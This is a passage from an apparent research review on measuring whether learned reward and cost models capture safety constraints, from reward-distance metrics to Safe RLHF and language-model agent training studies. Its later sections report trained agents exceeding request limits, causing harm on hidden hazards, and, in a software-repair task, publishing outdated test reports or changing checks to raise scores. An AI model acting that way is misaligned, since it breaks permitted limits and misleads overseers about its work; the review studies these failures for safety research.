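| Share of moves into the forbidden cell | EPIC distance with the penalty missing |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.49 |
| 1% | 0.28 |
| 0.1% | 0.10 |
| 0.01% | 0.03 |
| 0 | 0 |

An agent trained on this reward enters the forbidden cell in every episode, whichever row applies. With a share of 0.01%, the distance is about the same as for the best learned reward in the maze, which produced near-expert agents. The regret bound still holds, but only because $K$ is at least 10,000, which makes the bound too loose to be useful. $K$ is this large because the trained agent always makes a move that is only 0.01% of the sample. Fluri and colleagues' guarantee for low average error weakens in the same way.

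Since experimenters know where they put the constraint, they can sample many moves into penalised states. In the maze, mixing random and expert moves was enough to raise Mirage's distance to 0.40. But an unexpectedly high reward elsewhere could also draw the agent into danger, and nobody knows in advance where to sample to find one.

Even with good coverage, the distance doesn't measure safety. With 1% of moves into the forbidden cell, a learned penalty of 3 gives a distance of 0.24 and a penalty of 60 gives 0.25. The agent with the smaller penalty enters the cell every time and the other never does, so the unsafe reward scores slightly better. An excessive penalty counts as an error in EPIC, whereas a violation count changes only if the penalty falls below the threshold of 4.

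### Disagreements with behaviour, and later distances

McKinney and colleagues found that distance can also change over training without a matching change in behaviour. In their 10-by-10 grid, the learned rewards' EPIC distance from the true reward increased after 400,000 steps, although training the original agent for longer didn't harm the retrained agents.

This is compatible with the regret bound, which sets only an upper limit. A reward can become less accurate across the grid and still lead every agent to the goal. Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance can guarantee a minimum regret in every environment. If an environment moves the agent to a random state regardless of its action, all policies earn the same return and even the worst reward causes no regret.

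A distance that takes the environment into account can do better. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) criticises EPIC for comparing regret with the overall size of the reward instead of with what an agent could gain or lose. Suppose two rewards both assign 1,000 points to transitions that the environment doesn't allow, but disagree about the only real choice, which is worth 1 point. If the coverage distribution includes those transitions, the EPIC distance can be close to zero even though an agent trained on the wrong reward misses the only point it could have earned.

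One version of STARC replaces EPIC's first step with

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb E_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big],$$

where $S'$ follows the environment's real dynamics and $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected future return from state $s$ under some fixed policy $\pi$. Impossible moves then have no influence. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for a given finite environment, the distance gives both an upper and a lower bound on worst-case regret. Worst-case regret here covers every change of policy that the learned reward would count as no worse, so a large distance doesn't mean that the agent someone actually trains will do badly.

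Across 49,152 pairs of randomly generated rewards in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for the corresponding version of STARC. STARC is harder to use in large environments, where researchers have to estimate $V^\pi$ and the distance from samples. In a simulated robot-arm task with hand-written rewards, the estimated distance from the true reward was 0.90 for a shaped copy, which should have been 0, and 1.71 for the true reward's exact opposite. The estimates ranked five rewards in the expected order, but their absolute size meant little.

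EPIC's first step averages over all combinations of states, including impossible moves. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) notes that this means evaluating a learned reward on moves unlike its training data, where its values are inaccurate. The paper's alternative, DARD, uses a model of the environment to avoid most of the impossible moves. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, study the case where rewards are known for only a small share of moves. In an example with eight states, they gave one move many differently shaped versions of the same reward, which EPIC's first step should have turned into the same number. It did when every move was sampled, but when 77% were missing, the results had a standard deviation of 7.4.

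Their own distance, SRRD, adds further averages that rely mostly on moves in the sample. They tested it by using it to identify which agent a reward came from. The rewards were either hand-written or learned from the agent's behaviour. Across 28 combinations of task and reward type, SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 and DARD in 24, because it removes shaping better. It doesn't help with a missing penalty, because a penalised state that is absent from the sample still has no effect on the distance.

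### Inspecting a learned reward

The distance between two reward functions doesn't show which mistake the learned one contains. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) looked for mistakes by inspecting reward networks they had trained to predict a hand-written reward from examples of expert behaviour labelled with the correct reward values. This should be easier than learning from human feedback.

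In one grid, the goal is in either the top left or the bottom right corner, and the agent gets 1 point for covering it. The network receives one image from before each move and one from after. Michaud and colleagues calculated how strongly each pixel affected the output and found that the network mostly used the second image. This was suspicious because the agent hides the goal by covering it, so applying the true rule requires the first image, which shows where the goal was. They suspected that the network had learned to output 0 if a goal was visible in the second image and 1 if not.

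They checked this with images that would never occur in the game. With no goal anywhere, the reward network's output was close to 1 instead of 0. When the agent covered one of two goals, the output was close to 0 instead of 1, and with many goals it was strongly negative. The network had matched the true reward in training only because a missing goal always meant that the agent was standing on it.

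New agents trained on this reward nevertheless did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward, even in a grid with two goals. This is probably because covering one goal leaves only one visible, and the learned reward is higher for one visible goal than for two. Michaud and colleagues also describe a case, which they didn't test, where the learned reward should fail. If the grid contained an object that removed all the goals, the agent would go to that object and earn no true reward.

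They found a similar shortcut in the Atari game Seaquest, where the network responded mostly to the score display. Without the display, its predictions became much noisier, but agents trained on them still did better than random. Their return was 540, or 58% of what agents trained on the true reward achieved without the display. With the display, the return was 712, or 41% of what agents trained on the true reward achieved. The large change in the network's output therefore didn't reduce performance by a similar amount.

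These experiments had no safety constraint, but a learned penalty could also rely on a shortcut. If every hazard in the training data is red, a network may learn to penalise red objects, and agents trained with that penalty will still avoid all the planted hazards. Testing the network on a blue hazard would reveal the mistake before the network is used to train any agent.

Checking the reward for a single penalised state can still mislead. A network might subtract 20 points when the agent enters the forbidden cell and add 20 when it leaves, so crossing the cell carries no net penalty. Comparing the total rewards for a whole safe route and a whole unsafe one avoids this error. Michaud and colleagues warn that inspection may give a false sense of security, since it isn't guaranteed to find every problem.

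### A driver's test for agents

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) compare their approach to a driving test, in which an examiner asks a few questions instead of watching a driver for years. They call an agent aligned in an environment if its policy is optimal under the human's reward from every state. They aim to find a short list of questions that only aligned agents can pass.

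In the idealised case, the agent is rational, meaning it always takes an action that is best under its own reward. Both its reward and the human's are weighted sums of the same known features. Let $w'$ be the agent's weights. For each state, take a best action $a$ and a worse action $b$ according to the human's reward, and let $\Phi^{(s,a)}$ be the expected discounted feature totals from taking $a$ and then following the human's best policy. Brown and colleagues prove that the agent is aligned if

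$$w' \cdot \big(\Phi^{(s,a)} - \Phi^{(s,b)}\big) > 0$$

for every such state and pair of actions.

On the example grid, both routes reach the goal, but the long one has four more steps and one fewer visit to the forbidden cell. Without discounting, the condition is therefore $4w'_{\text{step}} - w'_{\text{cell}} > 0$. With a step weight of −1, the weight on the cell must be below −4, which is also the threshold for whether a trained agent enters the cell. In a larger environment, most states repeat conditions that other states impose, and removing the duplicates can leave a very short test.

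The examiner can check the conditions with one question by asking for the agent's weights. With $k$ features, the examiner can instead calculate the weights by asking for the rewards of at most $k$ suitably chosen states. The examiner can also ask which of two trajectories the agent prefers. In a grid where the goal is worth 50, each ordinary cell −1 and each water cell −50, two such questions are enough, one to check that the agent prefers reaching the goal to wandering around and one to check that it prefers ordinary cells to water.

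If the examiner can only ask which action the agent would take, no finite number of questions can guarantee alignment. An agent that takes the unsafe action 10% of the time in some state has a 35% chance of answering correctly ten times in a row. Brown and colleagues therefore tested three approximate methods for choosing the states to ask about. With any of the three, an aligned agent always passes, but an unsafe agent may pass too.

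- The critical-state method chooses states where the best action is much better than the average one. It asks many redundant questions, and the number grows with the size of the grid.
- A method from machine teaching asks about states along the most informative trajectories. It was the most accurate of the three, with only occasional false passes.
- The third method uses the states behind the shortest list of conditions. It needed the fewest questions but passed more misaligned agents than the machine-teaching method did.

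In grids with random rewards, the tests that asked for weights or preferences made no errors.

These tests all require that the examiner can write down the true reward. Brown and colleagues instead built tests for a driving simulator from preferences between pairs of trajectories. With simulated preferences, the best tests classified every reward correctly, and one needed only six questions. A small pilot with the researchers' own preferences reached at most 72% accuracy on a set of rewards chosen so that about half would be aligned. That figure is uncertain because the researchers labelled a reward as aligned if one optimal trajectory looked reasonable, which they say is unjustified. Tolerating small differences in value made the test more accurate at first, but too much tolerance made it pass more misaligned rewards.

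Brown and colleagues also show how to test the size of a penalty if the examiner can build artificial environments. In each state, the agent chooses between staying there forever and taking a gamble that puts it permanently in either the best or the worst state. On the example grid, the best state is the goal, with a true reward of 9 per step, and the worst is the forbidden cell, with −21. An ordinary cell has −1, which is 20/30, or 0.67, on a scale from 0 (the forbidden cell) to 1 (the goal). To check this value to within 0.05, the examiner uses two environments. From an ordinary cell, the agent should refuse the gamble in the one that offers a 62% chance of the goal and accept it in the one that offers 72%.

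An agent with a learned penalty of 5 would pass the basic test on the original grid. Here it fails, because its own reward values an ordinary cell at only 5/15, or 0.33, and it accepts a 38% risk of the forbidden cell. Passing in both environments limits the agent's loss in every environment with the same states and true reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a tolerance of 0.05 allows a loss of up to 10 when the highest possible return is 100. However, the examiner needs to know the agent's choice in every state and has to trust that the agent will behave just as rationally in other environments.

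Trained neural networks are rarely this consistent. If the answers come from the learned reward, they don't show whether the agent's policy follows that reward. Also, no weight can represent a safety rule that depends on something missing from the list of features. Brown and colleagues respond that features can be complex, that a neural network can learn them, and that an approximate list may still give a useful test.

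### Cost, access and blind spots

| Method | Access needed | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the agent | an environment and the true constraint | training and many test episodes | errors that matter only in other environments |
| EPIC | both rewards and a sample of moves | evaluating the rewards | missing penalties in rarely sampled states |
| STARC | both rewards and the environment's dynamics, or samples from them | estimating future returns | the same, if estimated from samples |
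| Inspection | the learned reward and realistic inputs | a researcher's time | problems nobody thinks to look for |
| Alignment questions | the agent's answers, known features, and the true reward or human preferences | designing the test once | inconsistent agents and missing features |

The alternatives usually take much less computation than training. In a simple task with hand-written rewards, Gleave and colleagues computed a rough version of EPIC in 17 seconds. The questions in an alignment test can be reused for any agent in the same environment.

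Only running the agent can reveal that training itself failed. If the agent breaks the rule, using EPIC to compare its learned reward with the true one helps explain why. When the two are close on a sample with many penalised states, the training algorithm becomes a more likely cause. When the distance is large, the learned reward is the first thing to check, though it may contain errors unrelated to the violations.

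Outside experiments, there is usually no true reward to compare with. Gleave and colleagues suggest measuring the distances between rewards learned with different methods or data, because a result several methods agree on is more likely to be right. Such agreement seems less reassuring for safety rules. If all the methods learn from demonstrations that never go near a hazard, they may all leave out the same penalty, and the distances between their rewards will be small.

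## Tests on language models

A simulator can record when a robot crosses a boundary, but there is no equally simple check for whether a written answer is harmful. Developers of chat models therefore train a cost model on people's judgements, and they sometimes use the same cost model to measure how safe the resulting chat model is. Language models that act as agents are easier to test, because software can record whether an agent used a tool without permission.

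### Separate models for helpfulness and harm

Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict when a user asks for something dangerous. Someone who compares a detailed answer with a refusal has to decide which goal matters more, so a single preference mixes the two. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to judge them separately. The annotators labelled an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, then ranked pairs of answers for helpfulness and, independently, for harmlessness.

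Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings with the Bradley-Terry model. They trained a cost model $C$ on the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. If annotators ranked answer $a$ as more harmful than answer $b$, the pair adds this loss:

$$-\ln\sigma(C_a - C_b)\;-\;\ln\sigma(s_a C_a)\;-\;\ln\sigma(s_b C_b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}} .$$

Here $s$ is 1 for an answer labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. The first term makes the cost of $a$ higher than that of $b$. The other two push the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it, so zero marks the limit.

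Ideally, no answer would have a positive cost. Reinforcement learning can't easily enforce this for every possible answer, so Dai and colleagues limited the average instead. The language model maximises its expected reward subject to

$$\mathbb E[C] + d \le 0,$$

where $d$ is a safety margin that the developers choose, and a Lagrangian method adjusts the weight on the cost. As with any soft constraint, the language model can meet this limit and still give some harmful answers.

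Dai and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, in three rounds. From the second round on, researchers looked for prompts that still produced harmful answers and added them to the training data. Human evaluators found the final model both more helpful and more harmless than the original. Later work also uses learned reward and cost models. For example, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) uses them to steer a language model as it writes, without retraining it.

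### Measuring safety with the cost model used in training

*BeaverTails* (2023), an earlier paper with a similar method, presents lower scores from a learned cost model as evidence that training made Alpaca-7B safer. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, use such scores for a formal guarantee. Their method, HC-RLHF, first trains a language model under a deliberately strict cost limit, then tests it on prompts held back from training. If the $m$ test answers have an average cost $\bar C$ and a standard deviation $s$, the model passes when

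$$\bar C + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m} \le \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is the limit and $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution. Suppose the limit is 0, the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 4. At 90% confidence, the upper bound is about −0.24 with 400 answers, so the model passes. With 25 answers the bound is 0.55, and the method returns no model.

In this example, the probability of returning a model that exceeds the limit is at most 10% if users' prompts resemble the test prompts. Chittepu and colleagues ran 30 trials at this confidence level and saw no failures. If the trials were independent, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 9.5%, just below the claimed 10%.

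However, a failure here means only that the average score from the learned cost model is too high. Suppose a language model gives harmful answers to 40% of prompts, and the cost model misses one in twenty of them. If training removes every harmful answer that the cost model recognises, the measured rate falls from 38% to zero, but the true rate is still 2%. The true rate may even rise above 2%, because harmful answers are often more helpful than safe ones and training then favours those that the cost model misses. More test prompts wouldn't reveal this, because they reduce the sampling error in the average score but don't correct the scores themselves.

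The limit is also hard to interpret because Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model on comparisons alone. Comparisons determine only the differences between costs, not which answers should have costs below zero.

As an outside check, GPT-4 compared answers from HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF, both applied to the same small Llama model. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's answer more harmless in 46 cases and Safe RLHF's in 29, with 25 ties. If the two were equally harmless, a gap at least this large would occur about 6% of the time. On a separate set of safety prompts, HC-RLHF won 28% of the overall comparisons, lost 17% and tied the rest.

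This is moderate evidence that HC-RLHF is safer than Safe RLHF, but it doesn't provide a violation rate. A model can win most comparisons and still give many harmful answers if the other model's answers are worse. The only absolute figures come from the learned cost model, which rated 97% to 99% of HC-RLHF's answers as safe.

### Harmless answers marked as unsafe

In control tasks, cost models trained on comparisons tended to underestimate costs. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, report the opposite problem for language models, where Safe RLHF's cost model marked most harmless answers as unsafe. They have an interest in this criticism because they propose a rival, a classifier trained only on safe and unsafe labels.

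Their theoretical argument is that comparisons outnumber labels. A prompt with $k$ answers has $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons but only $k$ labels. Suppose all five answers to a prompt are harmless and start with a cost of 0. The answer ranked most harmful is the worse one in four comparisons, and each comparison pushes its cost up with a strength of 0.5, for a total of 2. Its harmless label pushes the cost down with a strength of only 0.5, so the cost rises above zero.

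The loss that Dai and colleagues published doesn't seem to have this imbalance, because it includes both labels with every comparison. The label then counts four times, so the two pushes are equal at the start. As the other answers' costs fall, the upward push weakens and the answer's cost drops below zero. The objection is stronger against a cost model like HC-RLHF's, which has no labels to keep harmless answers' costs below zero.

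Pandit and colleagues also tested both cost models on answers to 1,000 prompts and had human experts review the answers.

| Answers from | Cost model | Marked safe | Experts agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 94 | 86 |
| Safe RLHF | rival classifier | 786 | 714 |
| rival method | Safe RLHF | 230 | 217 |
| rival method | rival classifier | 898 | 842 |

When either cost model marked an answer as safe, the experts agreed more than 90% of the time. But the experts considered at least 714 of Safe RLHF's answers safe, and its own cost model marked only 86 of them as safe. In one case it marked a refusal as unsafe, apparently because the refusal called the request dangerous and unethical.

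Such mistakes don't necessarily make the language model more cautious. If the cost model assigns a cost of 0.8 to both a refusal and a harmful answer, it gives the language model no incentive to refuse.

These counts are surprisingly extreme, given that Safe RLHF trains a language model to keep its average cost below zero. The cost model marked 906 of that language model's 1,000 answers as unsafe. The prompts may partly explain this, since they came from Pandit and colleagues' own test set, which includes jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past safety training). They also chose their classifier's labelling rule, which treats any information that could assist misuse as unsafe. If the experts applied a similar rule, that would favour the classifier.

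Pandit and colleagues also used their own classifier to compare the finished language models. On 120 jailbreak prompts, it marked 88% of their new model's answers as safe, compared with 18% of Safe RLHF's. Human judges saw a smaller difference on a broader set of 1,172 prompts, rating the new model's answer more harmless in 58% of cases and Safe RLHF's in 39%. The prompts differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the human comparison is better evidence because the new model wasn't trained to satisfy those judges.

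### Judging whole agent trajectories

An agent may take many harmless steps before it does something dangerous, so a reward model for agents has to judge whole trajectories. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, tested this ability with 1,171 pairs of trajectories in which language models used software tools. The reward model had to identify the better trajectory in each pair. Only 51 pairs concerned safety. In these, the worse trajectory might, for example, carry out a harmful request, refuse only after making some progress towards harm, or refuse a harmless request.

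The six reward models that give each trajectory a single score chose correctly in 49% to 59% of the safety pairs. With 51 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 36% and 64%, so none of the six was clearly better than chance. General-purpose language models, which compared the two trajectories directly, scored between 41% and 85%. GPT-5 scored highest, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 73% to 92%.

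Some judges missed a violation at the end of a trajectory when it followed many helpful steps. Others preferred an agent that declined because it lacked a tool to one that declined because the request was harmful. Accuracy fell sharply on very long inputs, but the safety pairs were too short to contribute to that result.

Wang and colleagues chose pairs that are hard to tell apart, so these reward models may recognise more obvious violations. Their results are still a reason to check a reward model on whole trajectories before using it to train an agent.

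### Rare harm and average reward

Two studies from November 2026 trained language-model agents on hand-written rewards and used software to check for violations. Mistakes in reward learning therefore can't explain the violations that remained.

In Dong and colleagues' tasks with hidden hazards, the agent can act directly, which is harmful if a hazard is present, or check first at a small cost. The reward is

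$$R = T - DH - \lambda\, n_{\text{calls}} - c_v\, n_{\text{checks}},$$

where $T$ is credit for the task, $H$ measures harm and $D$ sets the penalty for it. The last two terms charge for tool calls and checks, and in some tasks there is a further penalty for doing nothing. On CAPE-Bench, a set of tasks where a hidden fact determines whether an action is authorised, the hazard is present in 10% of episodes. Dong and colleagues set the cost of checking so that acting directly still earns 0.10 more on average.

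In one worked example, harm lowers the reward by 1.5 and checking lowers it by 0.3. If a harmless direct action earns 1 and one direct action in ten causes harm, acting directly earns $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-0.5) = 0.85$ on average and checking earns 0.7. The penalty for harm is five times the penalty for checking, but it applies only a tenth as often.

Dong and colleagues trained agents with GRPO, a common algorithm for language models that maximises average reward. The language model Qwen3-8B caused harm in 31.2% of the CAPE-Bench episodes that contained a hazard before it was trained, and in 86.3% afterwards. Its completion rate on tasks without a hazard rose from 64.8% to 85.9%, so a developer who looked only at reward and completed tasks would have seen an improvement.

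In the worked example, a larger penalty for harm would make checking better than acting directly. If harm lowered the reward by 6 instead of 1.5, acting directly would earn only 0.4 on average. Dong and colleagues tried a larger penalty on SafeTask, their own set of business tasks, by multiplying all negative rewards by 8, but the harm rate fell only from 99.7% to 94.3%. For a task with the median penalty (0.70) and the median hazard rate (8%), this change lowers the average reward for acting directly by about 0.39. Acting directly had originally earned at most 0.30 more than the best safe alternative. On a typical task, the safe alternative therefore earned more under the new reward, but training still didn't produce a safe agent.

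The reason is that GRPO rescales rewards. It runs each request several times, here 32, and gives each attempt the score

$$z_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s},$$

where $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes behaviour with a positive score more likely. If one attempt in 32 causes harm, its score can't fall below $-\sqrt{31}$, or about −5.6, however large the penalty.

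A larger penalty also changes nothing in groups where no harm occurs. Suppose the model acts directly in 22 attempts and checks first in 10. If no attempt causes harm, each attempt with a check scores −1.5, even if checking lowers the reward only slightly. If two of the direct attempts cause harm, each attempt with a check scores at most +0.26, however large the penalty. When 8% of attempts involve a hazard, these effects roughly cancel out over many groups, leaving almost no incentive to check.

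Dong and colleagues' remedy, tail-aware post-training (TAP), gives the worst attempts much more weight. It keeps the rescaled rewards but replaces the score with

$$A_i = 1 - \frac{32\,e^{-2z_i}}{\sum_j e^{-2z_j}} .$$

The table applies both formulas to a group with the rewards from the worked example.

| Attempts | Reward | Score with GRPO | Score with TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 act directly without harm | 1.0 | +0.51 | +1.00 |
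| 10 check first | 0.7 | −0.31 | +0.98 |
| 2 act directly and cause harm | −0.5 | −3.59 | −14.85 |
| **Total for acting directly** | | **+3.1** | **−9.8** |
| **Total for checking** | | **−3.1** | **+9.8** |

The next table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. As before, the harm rate covers only episodes with a hazard. Completion is the share of hazard-free episodes in which the agent finished the task. The version with a harm limit adds a Lagrangian constraint to GRPO.

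| Training | CAPE-Bench: harm | CAPE-Bench: completion | SafeTask: harm | SafeTask: completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 64.8% | 91.6% | 96.7% |
| GRPO | 86.3% | 85.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| GRPO with a harm limit | 91.4% | 95.3% | 99.1% | 99.4% |
| TAP | 0.0% | 94.9% | 66.5% | 99.0% |

TAP's best result, a harm rate of 0.0%, comes from a single training run on four types of task. With two other language models, TAP's harm rates on CAPE-Bench were 28% and 25%. On SafeTask, TAP reduced harm, but the three models still had harm rates of 57% to 82%. On CAPE-Bench, the harm limit worked better for the other two models than for Qwen3-8B, but their harm rates were still about 70%.

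Being more careful also lowers average reward. In a small test based on historical US investment returns, GRPO learned to choose shares, which returned an average of 12.2% a year, while TAP chose short-term government debt, which returned 3.3%.

### Accurate task scores and profitable violations

Dong and colleagues' reward penalises harm, but too weakly to make checking worthwhile on average. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) studies tasks whose instructions state the rules but whose rewards measure only task performance. In one task, an agent completes computing jobs using an external service and is allowed a limited number of requests. The software does not enforce the limit, and exceeding it lets the agent complete more genuine work. Every task can be solved within the rules, but at least one violation earns more reward than any solution that follows them.

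Shen used GRPO to train Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, on a mixture in which 25% of the tasks had such a conflict. In the other tasks, the agent could earn the full reward without exceeding its permissions. After 128 training updates, the agent committed a profitable violation in 47 of 48 attempts at the computing task. A violation is profitable if it earns more than the best possible solution that follows the rules.

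Early in training, an agent trained with 25% conflict tasks committed profitable violations in 18.8% of attempts, compared with 81.3% for an agent trained only on conflict tasks. Having fewer conflict tasks seems to have delayed the violations without preventing them, so an early test would have given a very different impression from a later one.

Reward and violations also rose together in a software-repair task, where the agent could raise its score by publishing outdated test reports or changing the checks. Violations rose from 1 in 48 attempts to all 48, while the agent did less genuine repair. Independent checks of the repaired software would reveal this problem. Similar checks wouldn't reveal the violations in the computing task, because the agent did real work there but without permission.

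Shen then subtracted a fixed penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of any attempt that broke a rule. The best policy follows the rules only if the penalty is larger than the reward gap:

$$\lambda > V_{\text{violating}} - V_{\text{compliant}},$$

where each $V$ is the highest task reward of its kind. The same condition gave the threshold of 4 on the example grid. Shen used a penalty of 1. In one release task, the best solution within the rules earned 0.87 and a known violation earned 0.91, so a penalty of 1 was far more than enough to outweigh that violation.

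The table gives results for the computing task, with 48 attempts in each condition. The first three rows are for when the agent has limited permission. The last row shows the average amount of work, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the agent has permission for more requests.

| | Untrained | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any violation | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Profitable violation | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
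| Completed without a violation | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Work with more permission | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The last row is evidence that the penalty did not simply teach the agent to avoid the external service. When the agent had more permission, it made more requests and did almost as much work as the agent trained without a penalty.

The penalty worked less well for an agent that had already learned to break the rules. After further training with the penalty, the agent still broke the rules in 34 of 48 attempts at the computing task, compared with 44 after further training without the penalty.

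Shen also tested the agents on 32 unseen tasks in which the rules for publishing a result changed while the agent was working. The agent trained on task reward alone completed 53.1% of attempts without a violation, and the one trained with the penalty completed 89.1%. The untrained model completed 67.2%, so part of the difference arose because training on task reward alone made the model worse. On harder tasks that also involved changing permissions, the agent trained with the penalty reached only 56.3%, compared with 42.2% for the untrained model.

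### Interpreting a violation count

On CAPE-Bench, the same reward produced a harm rate of 86.3% with GRPO and 0.0% with TAP. The reward was flawed in both cases because acting directly earned more on average, but anyone judging it by these rates would reach opposite conclusions. A retraining test with TAP might miss the same flaw in a learned reward, and an agent later trained on that reward with an ordinary algorithm could cause frequent harm. A retraining test should therefore use the algorithm that developers plan to use with the reward.

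As in the robot experiments, an informed agent, which is trained with the known penalty, is a useful control. In Shen's computing task, this agent still broke the rules in 8.3% of attempts, so a similar rate from an agent trained with a learned cost model would not be evidence that the cost model is faulty. A rate of 75% would be much stronger evidence, provided that both agents started from the same language model and had the same amount of training.

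It also helps to count separately the violations that earn more reward than the best solution within the rules. In the unseen tasks with changing publication rules, the agent trained on task reward alone broke a rule in 30 of 64 attempts, but only 6 of those violations earned more. The other 24 were probably mostly mistakes, such as publishing with an approval that no longer applied.

Experimenters can make the same distinction for a learned reward as on the example grid by comparing the learned return of each violating attempt with that of a known safe solution. When harm depends on chance, as in Dong and colleagues' tasks, they need to use the average return over many attempts, because a single harmful attempt scores badly even if taking the risk gives a higher learned return on average.
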